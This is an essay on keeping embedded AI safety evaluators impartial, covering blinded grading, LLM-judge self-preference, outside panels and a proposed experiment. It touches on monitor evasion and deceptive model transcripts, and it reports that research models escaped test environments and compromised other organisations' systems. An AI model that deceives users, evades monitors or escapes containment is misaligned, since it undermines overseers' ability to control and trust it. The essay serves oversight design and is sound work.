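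In *sequential unmasking*, the examiner studies the mark from the crime scene and writes down its features before seeing the suspect's print. Otherwise, the examiner might find features in a blurred mark because the suspect's print has them. This kind of circular reasoning contributed to the FBI wrongly matching Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint from the 2004 Madrid train bombings. *Biased and Biasing* describes how the FBI's laboratory then put more emphasis on working in a fixed order.

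The original method let examiners revise their notes afterwards as much as they liked, provided they documented each change. Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, thought this too permissive, since documenting a biased change does not prevent it. They proposed that examiners also record how confident they are in each initial judgement. A laboratory could then limit the number of changes, or have a second examiner do a blind review of any change to a judgement the first examiner had been confident in.

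An embedded evaluator could do the same with an agent's logs. Suppose the evaluator reads a log in which an agent copies a password file, rates it 7 out of 10 for severity and notes high confidence. An engineer then explains that the passwords were dummies, and the evaluator lowers the rating to 2 and records why. The engineer may well be right, so banning revisions would lose much of the benefit of working inside the company. But a record of both ratings lets readers see how much the final verdict depends on what the developer's staff told the evaluator.

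The few direct tests of these methods are discouraging. In *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024) gave fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of information about a case before they compared prints. Hiding the information made no difference. But the information may not have biased anyone in the first place, so this result doesn't show that blinding fails to remove bias. In *The Effects of Cognitive Bias, Examiner Experience*, Pena concludes that blinding needs more testing with experts and a wider range of evidence.

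Merlino, Dahir and colleagues (2020), in *Cognitive Human Factors and Forensic Document Examiner Methods and Procedures*, found that the recommended order of examination can reduce accuracy. They asked 85 document examiners to decide whether signatures were genuine. In half of the comparisons, the examiners saw the questioned signature alone before seeing it beside six known ones, as their training recommends. In the other half, they saw the known signatures first. They were right 81.0% of the time when they started with the questioned signature and 94.8% of the time when they started with the known ones.

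This experiment tested only the order in which examiners viewed the material. They gave no opinion until they had seen everything, and they heard no story about a suspect that could have biased them. Each examiner also made about 20 decisions, so the decisions were less independent than the analysis assumes. Still, a gap of 14 percentage points is large, and a plausible explanation is that someone who has studied a person's normal signature knows what to look for in a doubtful one.

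An embedded evaluator needs to know how a developer's agents normally behave before judging whether one has acted strangely, so withholding all context until after the first rating would be a mistake. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes a newer version of sequential unmasking that orders information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. By those criteria, an evaluator should see a sample of ordinary logs early and the engineer's account of the suspicious log late.

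### Sorting the tasks

Evaluators can hide different facts at different stages of an assessment.

| Task | What the evaluator need not know | What is hard to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Grading transcripts of a model's behaviour | Who built the model, and whether it is awaiting release | The model's writing style |
| Judging whether an attack was realistic | Whether the attack succeeded | The design of the system under attack |
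| Rating how severe a fault is | Whose system has the fault, and who found it | Technical details that identify the system |
| Setting a pass threshold | The results | How well recent models usually do |
| Choosing tests and deciding when to stop | Very little | The company, its staff and the results so far |
| Interviewing staff and inspecting records on site | Nothing useful | The company |

The realism of an attack may be the easiest judgment to blind. Anthropic, for example, considers its test with rewritten reward hacks unrealistically adversarial. Anyone who likes the company and knows how badly the monitor did has a reason to agree. If several people had rated the attack's realism from a description before the test, their opinion would be more convincing, whether or not they agreed with Anthropic. This would take almost no extra work, since evaluators have to describe an attack before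 they run it.

People who did not run a test can rate its severity, but they depend on a description from someone who did. Experts working for one side shift their emphasis in that side's favour, so an embedded evaluator could write an accurate but mild description, which would lead even an impartial rater to give a mild rating. Raters should therefore see the relevant logs as well as the summary. Hiding which company built the system is harder, because only two companies are publicly known to have hosted evaluators with broad inside access this year. A rater who knows nothing else about the system still has an even chance of guessing right.

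Setting a threshold in advance is also a form of blinding, because the people who choose it do not yet know whether the model will exceed it. This works only if they have not seen early results. A developer that tests its model throughout training usually has some idea of the final score, so outsiders without access to those tests would be better placed to choose the threshold.

On-site investigation, the main reason for embedding evaluators, cannot be blinded. An evaluator who traces which agents a monitor covers has to know whose agents they are, and probably also knows who built the monitor. Blinding can begin only when the evaluator passes a finding to someone else, and by then the evaluator has already decided where to look and when to stop.

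Blinding therefore mainly protects only two of the six decisions in an assessment: interpreting the results and rating their severity. In the earlier hypothetical example, bias at all six decisions cut the share of real faults that the public learned about from 74% to 53%. Removing the bias from these two decisions would raise the share to 59%, recovering about 30% of the loss. The gain would be larger if bias is worst where evaluators have the most to interpret, as the forensic experts' psychopathy scores suggest.

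### A worked example of blinded grading

Suppose a developer is about to release a model, and the embedded team has 60 transcripts in which the model may have deceived its user. A coordinator who will not do any grading gives the same tasks to models from two rival developers and selects 60 transcripts from each by the same rule. The coordinator replaces the names of models, companies and internal tools with neutral labels, puts all 180 transcripts in one format and shuffles them.

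Three raters, one from the embedded team and two from outside, independently score each transcript from 0 to 10 for severity and record their confidence. At ten minutes per transcript, this takes each rater 30 hours, or a little over two person-weeks in total. Apollo Research's engagement at OpenAI comes to about 100 person-weeks, so a few such exercises would use only a small part of it.

After scoring everything, the raters go through the transcripts again and guess which developer built each model. They should not guess earlier, because that would make them think about the source while scoring. Someone guessing at random would get about 60 of the 180 right, and would get 71 or more right less than 5% of the time. A rater who gets 65 right has shown no sign of recognising the models. One who gets 110 right can often tell them apart, so the blinding has largely failed for that rater.

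But a rater can guess the source of a transcript correctly without recognising the style. If one developer's models are known for their honesty, a rater might attribute all the mild transcripts to that developer and often be right. The coordinator can check for this by adding routine transcripts in which no model does anything wrong. A rater who identifies the source of those must be relying on style or on some detail that the coordinator forgot to remove.

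If a transcript's style reveals its source, the coordinator could have another model rewrite every transcript in plain prose and recruit new raters. However, rewriting could destroy evidence. An evaluator deciding whether a model meant to deceive someone may need the exact wording, since "I ran the tests" and "the tests should pass" are different claims. It would be safer to keep the original text of any disputed statement and accept that some raters will recognise the source.

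In the last step, the coordinator reveals the sources and passes on the developer's explanations, and the raters revise their scores where they see good reason. Even fair raters will probably lower more scores for the host than for its rivals, because nobody from the rival companies is there to explain their models' behaviour. The published assessment should therefore give both averages, say 5.8 before the explanations and 5.1 after them, and the reasons for the largest changes.

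Anyone can run a rival's public model, but other rival transcripts may be hard to get because developers do not usually share their unreleased models or the full reasoning behind a model's answers. The coordinator could instead mix in transcripts from the host's own earlier models. The raters would know which company made the models but not which transcripts could delay a launch, and that may be the most important fact to hide. The outside raters would also need permission to read confidential material, and the developer might require them to read it in its offices, though a week there is still much less exposure than four months.

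### Can a model do the grading?

Three people can grade 180 transcripts, but not the many thousands that a large test produces, so evaluators often have a language model grade them. A model seems like an ideal neutral rater because it has no personal ties to the developer's staff and no career to protect.

Models have their own bias, though. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that language models scored their own text higher than text that people considered equally good. GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now long out of date, could also recognise their own writing better than chance, and models trained to recognise it better also favoured it more. Removing the author's name would therefore not blind a model grading its own text, because it can identify the source from the writing.

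This bias is hard to measure because a model that prefers its own answers may have written better ones. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a grader's scores for its own answers with scores from other models, which it uses as a proxy for true quality. Suppose a grader gives its own answers an average of 8 and a rival's answers 6. If the other models give the same answers 7.5 and 6, then quality explains 1.5 points of the gap and self-preference explains 0.5.

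Because the reference models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3) are also language models, they may share some of the grader's preferences, which would make the method underestimate the bias. *Beyond the Surface* acknowledges that stronger reference models could give more accurate measurements. The experiments also limited answer length and swapped the order in which the grader saw the answers, to keep the graders' other habits from affecting the result.

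A grader's self-preference was affected by the style of the answers and by the data used in the later stages of its training, and changing either could reduce it. A developer often trains several models on similar data, so using a different model from the same company as the grader may not remove the bias. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) also work on measuring and correcting this bias in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, and their published code and data should make it easier for evaluators to test a grader before relying on it.

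It is uncertain how far these results apply to safety assessments. A model could prefer its own answers without excusing its own misconduct. *Beyond the Surface* also left out agent tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions. These tasks produce many of the transcripts that embedded evaluators most need to grade.

The host's own grader is the easiest for an embedded evaluator to use because it is already connected to the logs, it costs nothing extra and the developer's staff know how to run it. But it may be grading its own behaviour or that of a closely related model. The developer has also decided what the grader counts as harmful, perhaps with the same standards it used to train the model under test. Even an unbiased evaluator would pass on any leniency in the grader, and the large number of transcripts would make the result look more reliable than it is.

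Using a grader from another developer would help, although the host is unlikely to send confidential logs to a competitor. An open-weight model, which anyone can download, could run on the host's computers instead. The evaluator should fix the grader's version and instructions before seeing any results. Otherwise someone could keep adjusting the instructions until the number of failures looked reasonable.

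People should also grade a random sample of the transcripts that the grading model passed, without knowing its verdict. Checking only those it flagged would catch false alarms but not missed faults. The sample has to be fairly large to be reassuring. If the model passes 2,000 transcripts and people find no serious faults in a random sample of 150, the true rate of serious faults could still be as high as 2% (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval), or about 40 of the 2,000 transcripts.

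## Do outside panels, separate payment and publication rights protect the verdict?

Checking a random sample of verdicts works on human evaluators as well as on grading models. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports the strongest field experiment on protecting an auditor's verdict. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the researchers combined random checks of verdicts with new rules about who chose and paid environmental auditors, then measured whether the auditors reported the truth.

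### An experiment with 473 factories

Since 1996, many polluting plants in Gujarat have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hires and pays its own auditor, who visits for about a day in each of three seasons to measure the pollution in the plant's waste water and chimney smoke. The auditor reports to the plant and the state's Pollution Control Board.

The system already had formal safeguards. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three consecutive years, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would cost around 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile factory. Many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

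The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They randomly assigned each of these plants an auditor, who received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also paid auditors for accuracy. The half whose readings best matched the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

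Late in the second year, the colleges ran backchecks at some of the other plants too, which showed how auditors behaved under the old rules.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | About 85% | About 67% |
| According to the backchecks | About 56% | About 62% |
| Gap | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance. Under the old rules, auditors mostly reported readings just below the limit. For airborne particles, 73% of their readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backchecks. A reading in that range makes a plant look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

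In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once. Under the new rules, the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report that a reading met the limit, so better auditors volunteering for the new scheme does not explain the result.

Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the pollution limit hardly rose.

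This pattern makes sense because the board saves its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the plants. An AI developer risks bad publicity from an unfavourable assessment, but seldom a penalty that severe. More honest evaluators might therefore affect developers' behaviour less than more honest auditors affected the behaviour of the plants.

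### Which part of the package worked?

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each measure separately, so the experiment shows only that the package worked as a whole. They also argue that the measures depend on each other. Paying auditors from a central fund does little if the plant can still choose a lenient one. Random assignment does not help if the fee is too low to pay for the samples, and auditors who are paid more could still take bribes if no one checks their work.

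The timing provides some evidence that accuracy pay had an effect. When the bonuses began, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. It had been falling until then, probably because the plants were getting cleaner. But the bonuses started everywhere at the same time, so another change at the start of that year could have contributed.

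The evidence that the backchecks mattered on their own is weaker. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if they had recently had a backcheck at one, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

Random assignment probably stopped plants from choosing their own auditors and often replaced someone who knew the managers with a stranger. The experiment therefore can't show that money caused all of the false reporting. Still, an auditor who saw a plant for three days a year had little time to grow fond of anyone there. Inventing readings to keep a client is also much cruder than reading an ambiguous log too generously, and a remedy for one may not fix the other.

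### What would carry over to AI?

The backchecks worked because pollution can be measured objectively, so a second technician can sample the same pipe and compare the numbers. The same approach would suit the more objective parts of a safety assessment, such as the share of a fixed set of attacks that a monitor catches.

Suppose an embedded evaluator has softened five test results, and each result has a 20% chance of being rechecked. The chance that at least one is rechecked is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. With ten softened results, it is 89%. An evaluator who knew this would have good reason to be careful, even though 80% of the results would never be rechecked.

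However, someone who rechecks whether an attack was realistic can only offer another opinion. Backchecks also miss tests that nobody ran. Gujarat's rules listed the pollutants every auditor had to measure, while an embedded evaluator largely decides what to test. Backchecks would therefore work best if somebody fixed the list of tests in advance and the checker added a few of their own.

Paying evaluators from a central fund would hardly affect METR, which takes no fee from the developers it assesses, but it would matter more to Apollo Research, which normally charges its clients. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the leading AI companies pay into a common fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own industry body, would help to start. This would make evaluators less dependent on any single company. But if the companies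 controlled the fund together, they would all have an interest in lenient evaluators.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund evaluators, on the grounds that safety claims still rest on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The experience in Gujarat suggests that this body should also have the power to assign evaluators. If developers could still choose among accredited evaluators, a reputation for leniency would help evaluators win business, no matter who paid them.

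The fund would also have to pay enough to cover the cost of the work. In Gujarat, the new flat fee did this, but the market price had not. A fixed fee for an AI assessment could still encourage evaluators to do too little work if they could keep more of it by stopping early, so paying for their time would be safer.

### The terms evaluators have asked for

Evaluators have started to write rules for themselves. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce, one of the four assessors at OpenAI, founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside evaluators. The forum published a standard, AEF-1, in December 2025. More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter published in September.

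The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control of their reports, including the conclusions. They say developers should not own or govern evaluators, give them other significant business, or pay them according to what they find. They also want evaluators to have access similar to that of a developer's highly privileged employees, including private conversations with staff.

Some of their other conditions are less obvious and may be more useful against leniency. They say each developer should host several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with each other and with the company's staff. Comparing evaluators makes it easier to notice one who has become too generous. They also say evaluators should be able to speak directly to the company's board, which would help when the people an evaluator works with every day are responsible for the fault.

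The signatories would let a developer remove material from a publication only if it affects intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security or public safety, and only within a limited time. METR accepted a broader redaction right for its study of research acceleration. SecureBio does not let developers redact its results to hide unfavourable findings, and it tells readers whether redactions materially affect its conclusions.

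The letter also calls for protection against retaliation and mentions two forms, lawsuits and the loss of funding. It does not mention the loss of future access, even though METR's own account suggests that its evaluators have most reason to fear this. A developer can retaliate without a lawsuit by declining to renew an agreement.

#### Gaps in the AEF-1 standard

Under AEF-1, evaluators fill in a checklist about their independence. For example, they state whether anyone working on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. Bak-Coleman points out that this misses people who recently left the company, used to consult for it or hope to join it.

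This has already mattered in METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic. One evaluator was in talks with the company about a job, but METR could still correctly answer "no" to the question about simultaneous employment. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman cites that disclosure, but another organization could follow the same checklist and leave them out. The journal PNAS, by comparison, asks its authors about competing interests from the previous four years.

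By Bak-Coleman's reading, the checklist also has no question that would reveal that an evaluator's sister works at the developer. Such a question would be simple to add, because family ties are easy to define. Friendship is harder to cover. A form can include a question about whether two people have shared a home or a business, but asking how much they like each other would be intrusive and probably useless.

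Even with full disclosure, readers who learned that an evaluator was discussing a job with the developer wouldn't know how far to discount the verdict. When a tie is that strong, moving the evaluator to another project would be better than disclosing the tie and letting them continue.

#### Cooling-off periods and an auditor of auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends requiring evaluators to disclose financial relationships, and also recommends cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and auditing, in either direction. A long enough period would have made the job talks at Anthropic pointless while the study was under way. The paper also calls for standard terms of engagement, so that a developer can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies.

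They propose enforcing such rules through an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an organisation's accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees financial auditors in the United States. It could also run backchecks, since it would have less interest than the developer or the evaluator in a favourable result.

Apollo Research's policy of keeping people with a financial interest off an evaluation is a better safeguard than disclosure, because readers don't have to guess how much the money mattered. But the policy doesn't prevent bias in an evaluator who has no financial interest and has come to admire the host developer.

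### What does the law add?

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For models that could pose risks on a large scale, it calls for independent outside evaluators in addition to the developer's own tests. It makes exceptions, such as when a developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing its rules for such models.

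The Code calls for "appropriate" access without settling what that means in practice, so a developer could comply without embedding anyone. Qualifications and independence also need defining, and the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop about both. A narrow definition could leave almost nobody eligible and make the exception for failed searches easy to use, while a loose one would let a developer appoint people close to it.

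Illinois's SB 315 relies instead on an annual audit. That works well for parts of a company that change slowly, such as who has the authority to stop a release, but less well for monitoring software, which engineers may rewrite several times between audits. Leniency, though, depends more on who chooses the auditor than on how often audits happen. A developer that picks and pays its own auditor has the same arrangement that produced the false readings in Gujarat.

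The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) surveys other American proposals, including federal bills, executive actions and industry plans. In *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), the same organisation warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people. A legal duty to obtain an assessment could have that effect if it gave developers a certificate to point to after an accident without making assessors any stricter.

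### Which measure addresses which cause?

None of these measures addresses every cause of leniency. The following table is inferred from how each measure works, since nobody has tested them on AI evaluators.

| Measure | What it should reduce | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Payment from a common fund | Fear of losing fees | Friendship, group membership and the need for access |
| Assignment by someone other than the developer | Selection of friendly evaluators, and the hope of being chosen again | Closeness that develops after arrival |
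| Cooling-off period before joining the developer | Hope of a job there | Ties that have nothing to do with a career |
| Editorial control and a right to publish | Pressure to change a conclusion | Sincere belief in a conclusion that is too kind |
| Access guaranteed for a fixed term | Fear of removal | Worry about renewal, and dependence on helpful staff |
| Random rechecks | Careless or false results | Tests nobody ran, and questions without a right answer |
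| Verdict by an outside panel | Friendship and group membership when someone judges the evidence | The same influences when someone gathers it |

Editorial control protects evaluators who want to write something the developer dislikes, but an evaluator who identifies with the developer may not want to. If they sincerely believe that a monitor is good enough, neither full editorial control nor a guaranteed income would stop them from publishing that belief. Moore's agents leaned towards their clients even when they were paid a flat fee and gave their judgments in private.

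These protections could even make leniency harder to spot, if a list of publication rights reassures readers the way the code of ethics reassured Burt's external auditors.

Editorial control is still worth keeping, because without it the developer could overrule an honest evaluator. But it doesn't reduce evaluators' identification with the developer, and the most direct remedy for that is to have someone else reach the verdict.

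### Letting an outside panel reach the verdict

In a two-stage review, embedded staff gather the evidence and an outside panel interprets it. Clinical trials often use a similar process, in which doctors at each hospital send in a patient's records and a separate committee decides, for example, whether the patient had a heart attack.

For an AI developer's monitoring system, the review could work as follows:

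1. Before testing starts, the panel and the embedded team agree on the questions and on a minimum set of tests.
2. The embedded team runs those tests and follows any other leads. It keeps the original logs, the hours it spent on each attack, and a list of attacks it considered but did not try.
3. The panel reads the logs and writes down provisional ratings before it learns what the embedded team or the developer thinks.
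4. Both then explain the context and answer questions, and the panel can ask for more tests.
5. The panel votes without them and publishes its conclusion, along with any dissent from its own members or from the embedded team.

Bak-Coleman describes a useful rule from the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, under which experts with a relevant tie to a drug or device company can join the discussion but cannot vote on the recommendations that tie affects. An embedded evaluator would be in a similar position, knowing the system best but also being the most exposed to its makers.

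A panel could take over interpreting the results, rating severity, wording the conclusion and deciding which redactions to contest. In the earlier hypothetical example, the public would learn of about 66% of real faults if those four decisions were free of bias, compared with 59% when blinding protects two. The rest of the loss comes from decisions about what to test and how hard to try, which the embedded team would still largely control. The panel's right to ask for more tests should reduce that loss, but only when a member thinks of the missing test.

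Like blinded raters, the panel needs the raw logs as well as the embedded team's summary. It should be able to open any log, and should pick some at random.

Security makes this difficult. Under its norms, Apollo Research shares sensitive information with as few people as is practical, and a list of ways around a developer's monitor is among the most sensitive information there is. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting only part of an audit team see certain material, on the developer's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The same arrangement could work for a panel. Five people spending a week each in a reading room would add only 5 person-weeks to an engagement, and they would meet the developer's staff only at the hearing.

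The panel must also be free of the friendships that evaluators form with the developer's staff. Adding members reduces the random error in the panel's average judgement, but not a bias that the members share. If five reviewers each lean towards the developer by 0.3 standard deviations, their average does too. A single reviewer who knows nobody at the company could therefore protect the verdict better than five who used to work with its head of safety.

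A smaller version would have one outsider re-rate only the borderline findings, because blatant faults tend to be rated honestly anyway. It would take a few days and fit inside the agreements developers have already signed, provided the outsider could see the logs. This seems the better place to start. A full panel is worth convening mainly when the verdict will decide something, such as whether to release a model.

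### Could rival developers review each other?

Rival developers have a reason to look for faults in each other's models and the skills to find them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results that August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 cooperated with misuse more readily than it would like, and that the reasoning model o3 did about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often refused to answer when they were unsure, which reduced false statements but made the models less useful.

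Each company published some praise and some criticism of the other. The exchange also showed the value of tests that a developer did not design for its own models. But it is weak evidence that rivals are impartial, because each side knew the other was about to publish too, which gave both a reason to be polite. A company that relied on such exchanges might learn to go easy on a rival that went easy on it.

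The two companies tested models from outside, so the exchange resembled external evaluation more than embedding. To judge whether OpenAI monitors its internal agents properly, Anthropic's staff would have to read OpenAI's logs, which could reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Neither company seems likely to agree to that. A rival could more easily design attacks for an embedded team to run, and learn only whether each attack worked. Even that would need care, since the rival could learn from the results where the host is weak.

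Reviewers from a rival company may also know the people whose work they review. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and people continue to move between the leading companies. Some reviewers would therefore be judging the work of former colleagues, whom they might like or have fallen out with.

Commercial interest could also make an evaluator with ties to a rival developer too harsh. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 does not expressly stop one developer from controlling an organisation that evaluates its competitor, though it requires the evaluator to disclose a competitor's shares. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 Goodfire became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. The public announcements do not show that Anthropic controls Goodfire or still holds its stake. Still, OpenAI could reasonably wonder whether the investment had biased an unfavourable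 report, and could cite the investment to dismiss a report that was correct.

The backcheckers in Gujarat avoided this problem because they came from engineering colleges that audited a different class of plants. They had the right equipment but did not compete for the same clients. University laboratories or government testers would be more like those backcheckers than a rival developer would, even if their equipment is less up to date.

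### Can outsiders judge what they have not seen?

The most serious objection to outside panels is that outsiders know too little. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a log can record that a monitor raised an alarm but may not record that the person who receives the alarms has stopped reading them. An embedded evaluator might learn that in casual conversation. A panel that disregards everything outside the file would lose some of the information that embedding is meant to provide.

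The panel can hear insiders' evidence as testimony and say how much it relied on that evidence. If an insider rates a risk lower because of a second safeguard, the insider can usually point to the safeguard, and someone can test it. If the only argument for a lower rating is that the engineers are careful, the panel has good reason to keep the higher one.

The opposite danger is to treat access as a guarantee. AI companies have promised to let outsiders into their operations, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make sure the results are useful. The title draws a good distinction, because the public can't tell which systems six people examined, or how hard they tried, just from knowing that they have badges and laptops. Two-stage review would force evaluators to use their access to produce evidence that others can judge.

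An outside panel still needs someone inside the company to collect evidence. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that research models had broken out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what had happened. A panel without embedded staff would have had no evidence to assess until the companies chose to disclose the incidents.

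Panels also take time, because members have to agree on a date, read the file and debate it, while the developer may want to release a model within weeks. A panel that always reports late will lose its influence, but if it hurries, it will rely on the embedded team's summary. It would help to handle urgent faults separately. Evaluators should report a fault such as a group of unmonitored agents on the day they find it, and the panel can spend longer on whether the monitoring system as a whole is good enough. A developer that does not want to wait could publish the embedded team's verdict as provisional, although a provisional pass might be hard to withdraw after the release.

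The hardest constraint on outside panels may be the small number of experts who understand AI monitoring well enough to judge it, and these experts tend to know each other. At least nine people who worked on *Frontier AI Auditing* also signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter. *Frontier AI Auditing* had contributors from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and four of the eight people who wrote the case for embedding with Charnock and colleagues had also worked on it. This overlap is expected among people who share an interest and isn't improper, but a panel of well-known names from the field would probably include friends of the evaluators, the developer's staff, or both.

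Not every panel member needs to be an AI specialist. A statistician can tell whether 150 transcripts are enough to support a claim, and an air accident investigator can recognize when everyone assumed that somebody else was watching the alarm. Such people may be easier to mislead about technical details, so the panel would also need at least one or two specialists. An outside body could keep a list of people willing to serve and draw each panel by lot, after removing anyone with close ties to the developer or the embedded team. The developer could object to someone on security grounds, but only a limited number of times, since otherwise it could choose the panel by elimination.

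## How could the bias be measured among AI evaluators?

Nobody appears to have tested directly whether AI red teamers or auditors judge a developer more kindly after joining it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) calls for research on how cognitive biases, conflicts of interest and organisational conditions affect AI evaluators' judgements, and suggests building on work on auditors and other professionals.

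A few studies come close to measuring this bias. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) gave people different framings of the AI models they used, and their evaluations followed their expectations more than the models' performance. But the participants were users with no tie to a developer. Other studies test AI models as judges. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), models rated answers 8 to 10 percentage points more informative when the answers falsely carried the judge's own name. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) tested judge models from seven companies and found no significant partiality towards their own company.

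Comparing an AI judge's scores with those of judges from other developers can help show whether it favours its own developer's models. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 450 transcripts and rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than others. Judges from OpenAI and Google also preferred the Claude models, by 0.39 and 0.35 points, so the gap probably reflects better behaviour rather than favouritism. A test of human evaluators would also need ratings of the same material from people with no tie to the developer.

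### An experiment with swapped names

A good model is Murrie's study of forensic experts, in which professionals were randomly assigned to a side, believed the job was real, and all received the same files. Suppose two developers agree to take part and a university runs the experiment. Each evaluator spends a day with one of the developers, chosen at random, then two days reviewing six files. Each file describes a monitoring system and includes logs, test results and the engineers' explanations.

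Three files carry the name of the evaluator's host and three carry the other developer's. The researchers swap the names between evaluators so that each file carries each name equally often. If evaluators rate files more favorably under their host's name, the files' contents can't be the reason. The researchers embed half the evaluators with each developer, so a general belief that one company is more careful also cancels out.

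The researchers plant flaws in four of the files and leave one file under each company name without flaws. Experts who see no company names score every flaw's severity beforehand. A few flaws should be blatant, but most should be borderline, where any bias is most likely to show.

The flaws also have to be easy enough to find. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 human auditors fully identified only 17% of the planted flaws. If evaluators with no tie to the developer find half the flaws, a shift toward leniency of 0.3 standard deviations would lower the share of flaws found by 12 percentage points. If they find only 17%, the same shift would lower it by only 6 or 7 points, which would be harder to detect. Researchers should therefore use a pilot to choose flaws that about half of evaluators find.

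The deception needs care, because a participant might repeat an invented fault about a real company. The researchers would have to explain the deception afterwards and ask participants whether they had guessed it. Quite a few might have, because AI evaluators' own work includes testing whether models notice that they are being tested.

### What to record

Evaluators first report the flaws they found in each file. They are paid by the hour and may stop early, so the time they spend on each file shows whether they put less effort into the host's files. The clean files show how often they raise false alarms. Without them, a merely suspicious evaluator would look better than an accurate one.

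After handing in their own lists of flaws, the evaluators should all receive the full list of planted flaws and rate the severity of each from 0 to 10. If they rated only the flaws they had found, a lenient evaluator who missed the borderline ones might give a higher average rating than a fair one.

Evaluators' final verdict is whether the safeguards suffice. They should also give their confidence from 0 to 100, because a yes or no alone loses information. Detecting a fall from 50% to 38% between two groups takes about 275 people in each with yes-or-no answers, compared with 174 for the equivalent shift on a continuous scale.

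### Separating the ties

An experiment that gave every embedded evaluator a badge, new friends and a reason to want to return could show that embedding causes leniency, but not which of these three ties causes it. Researchers could instead assign each tie by a separate coin toss, which makes eight combinations.

| Tie to the host | Evaluators with it | Evaluators without it |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Get the host's badge and a named place on its assessment team | Get a university badge |
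| Personal contact | Spend the first day on a practice task beside the host's engineers | Do the same task alone, somewhere else |
| Future access | Learn that the host will read their report before deciding whether to invite them back | Learn that the university will assign the next job by lot |

The university pays everyone the same. As a baseline, the researchers also randomly assign a "host" to each evaluator with none of the ties, but this assignment exists only in their records.

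The ties won't separate perfectly, because someone who spends a pleasant day with the engineers may start to feel like a member even without a badge. A short identification questionnaire at the end, like those given to auditors, would show how far this had happened.

### How many evaluators would it take?

Researchers usually plan for 80% power at 5% significance, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of the chosen size and a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. A comparison of two groups then needs about 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people in each group, where *d* is the difference between the group means in standard deviations. That is about 174 people per group for *d* = 0.3 and 63 for *d* = 0.5.

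Having each person rate both developers' files greatly reduces the number of people needed, because a strict evaluator is strict with both developers and the strictness cancels out in the comparison. If a person's average scores for the two developers correlate at *r*, the study needs about 2(1 − *r*) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*² people. With *r* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.3, this comes to 53. The value of *r* is a guess, and at 0.5 the number rises to about 87. Using more files per person would make the averages steadier and raise *r*.

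To learn whether one tie adds to the bias, the researchers have to compare about 105 people who have it with about 105 who don't. Everyone counts in all three comparisons, so the same 210 people are enough to test all three ties.

| Design | Total for *d* = 0.3 | Total for *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups, each rating one developer's files | 348 | 126 |
| One group rating both developers' files | 53 | About 20 |
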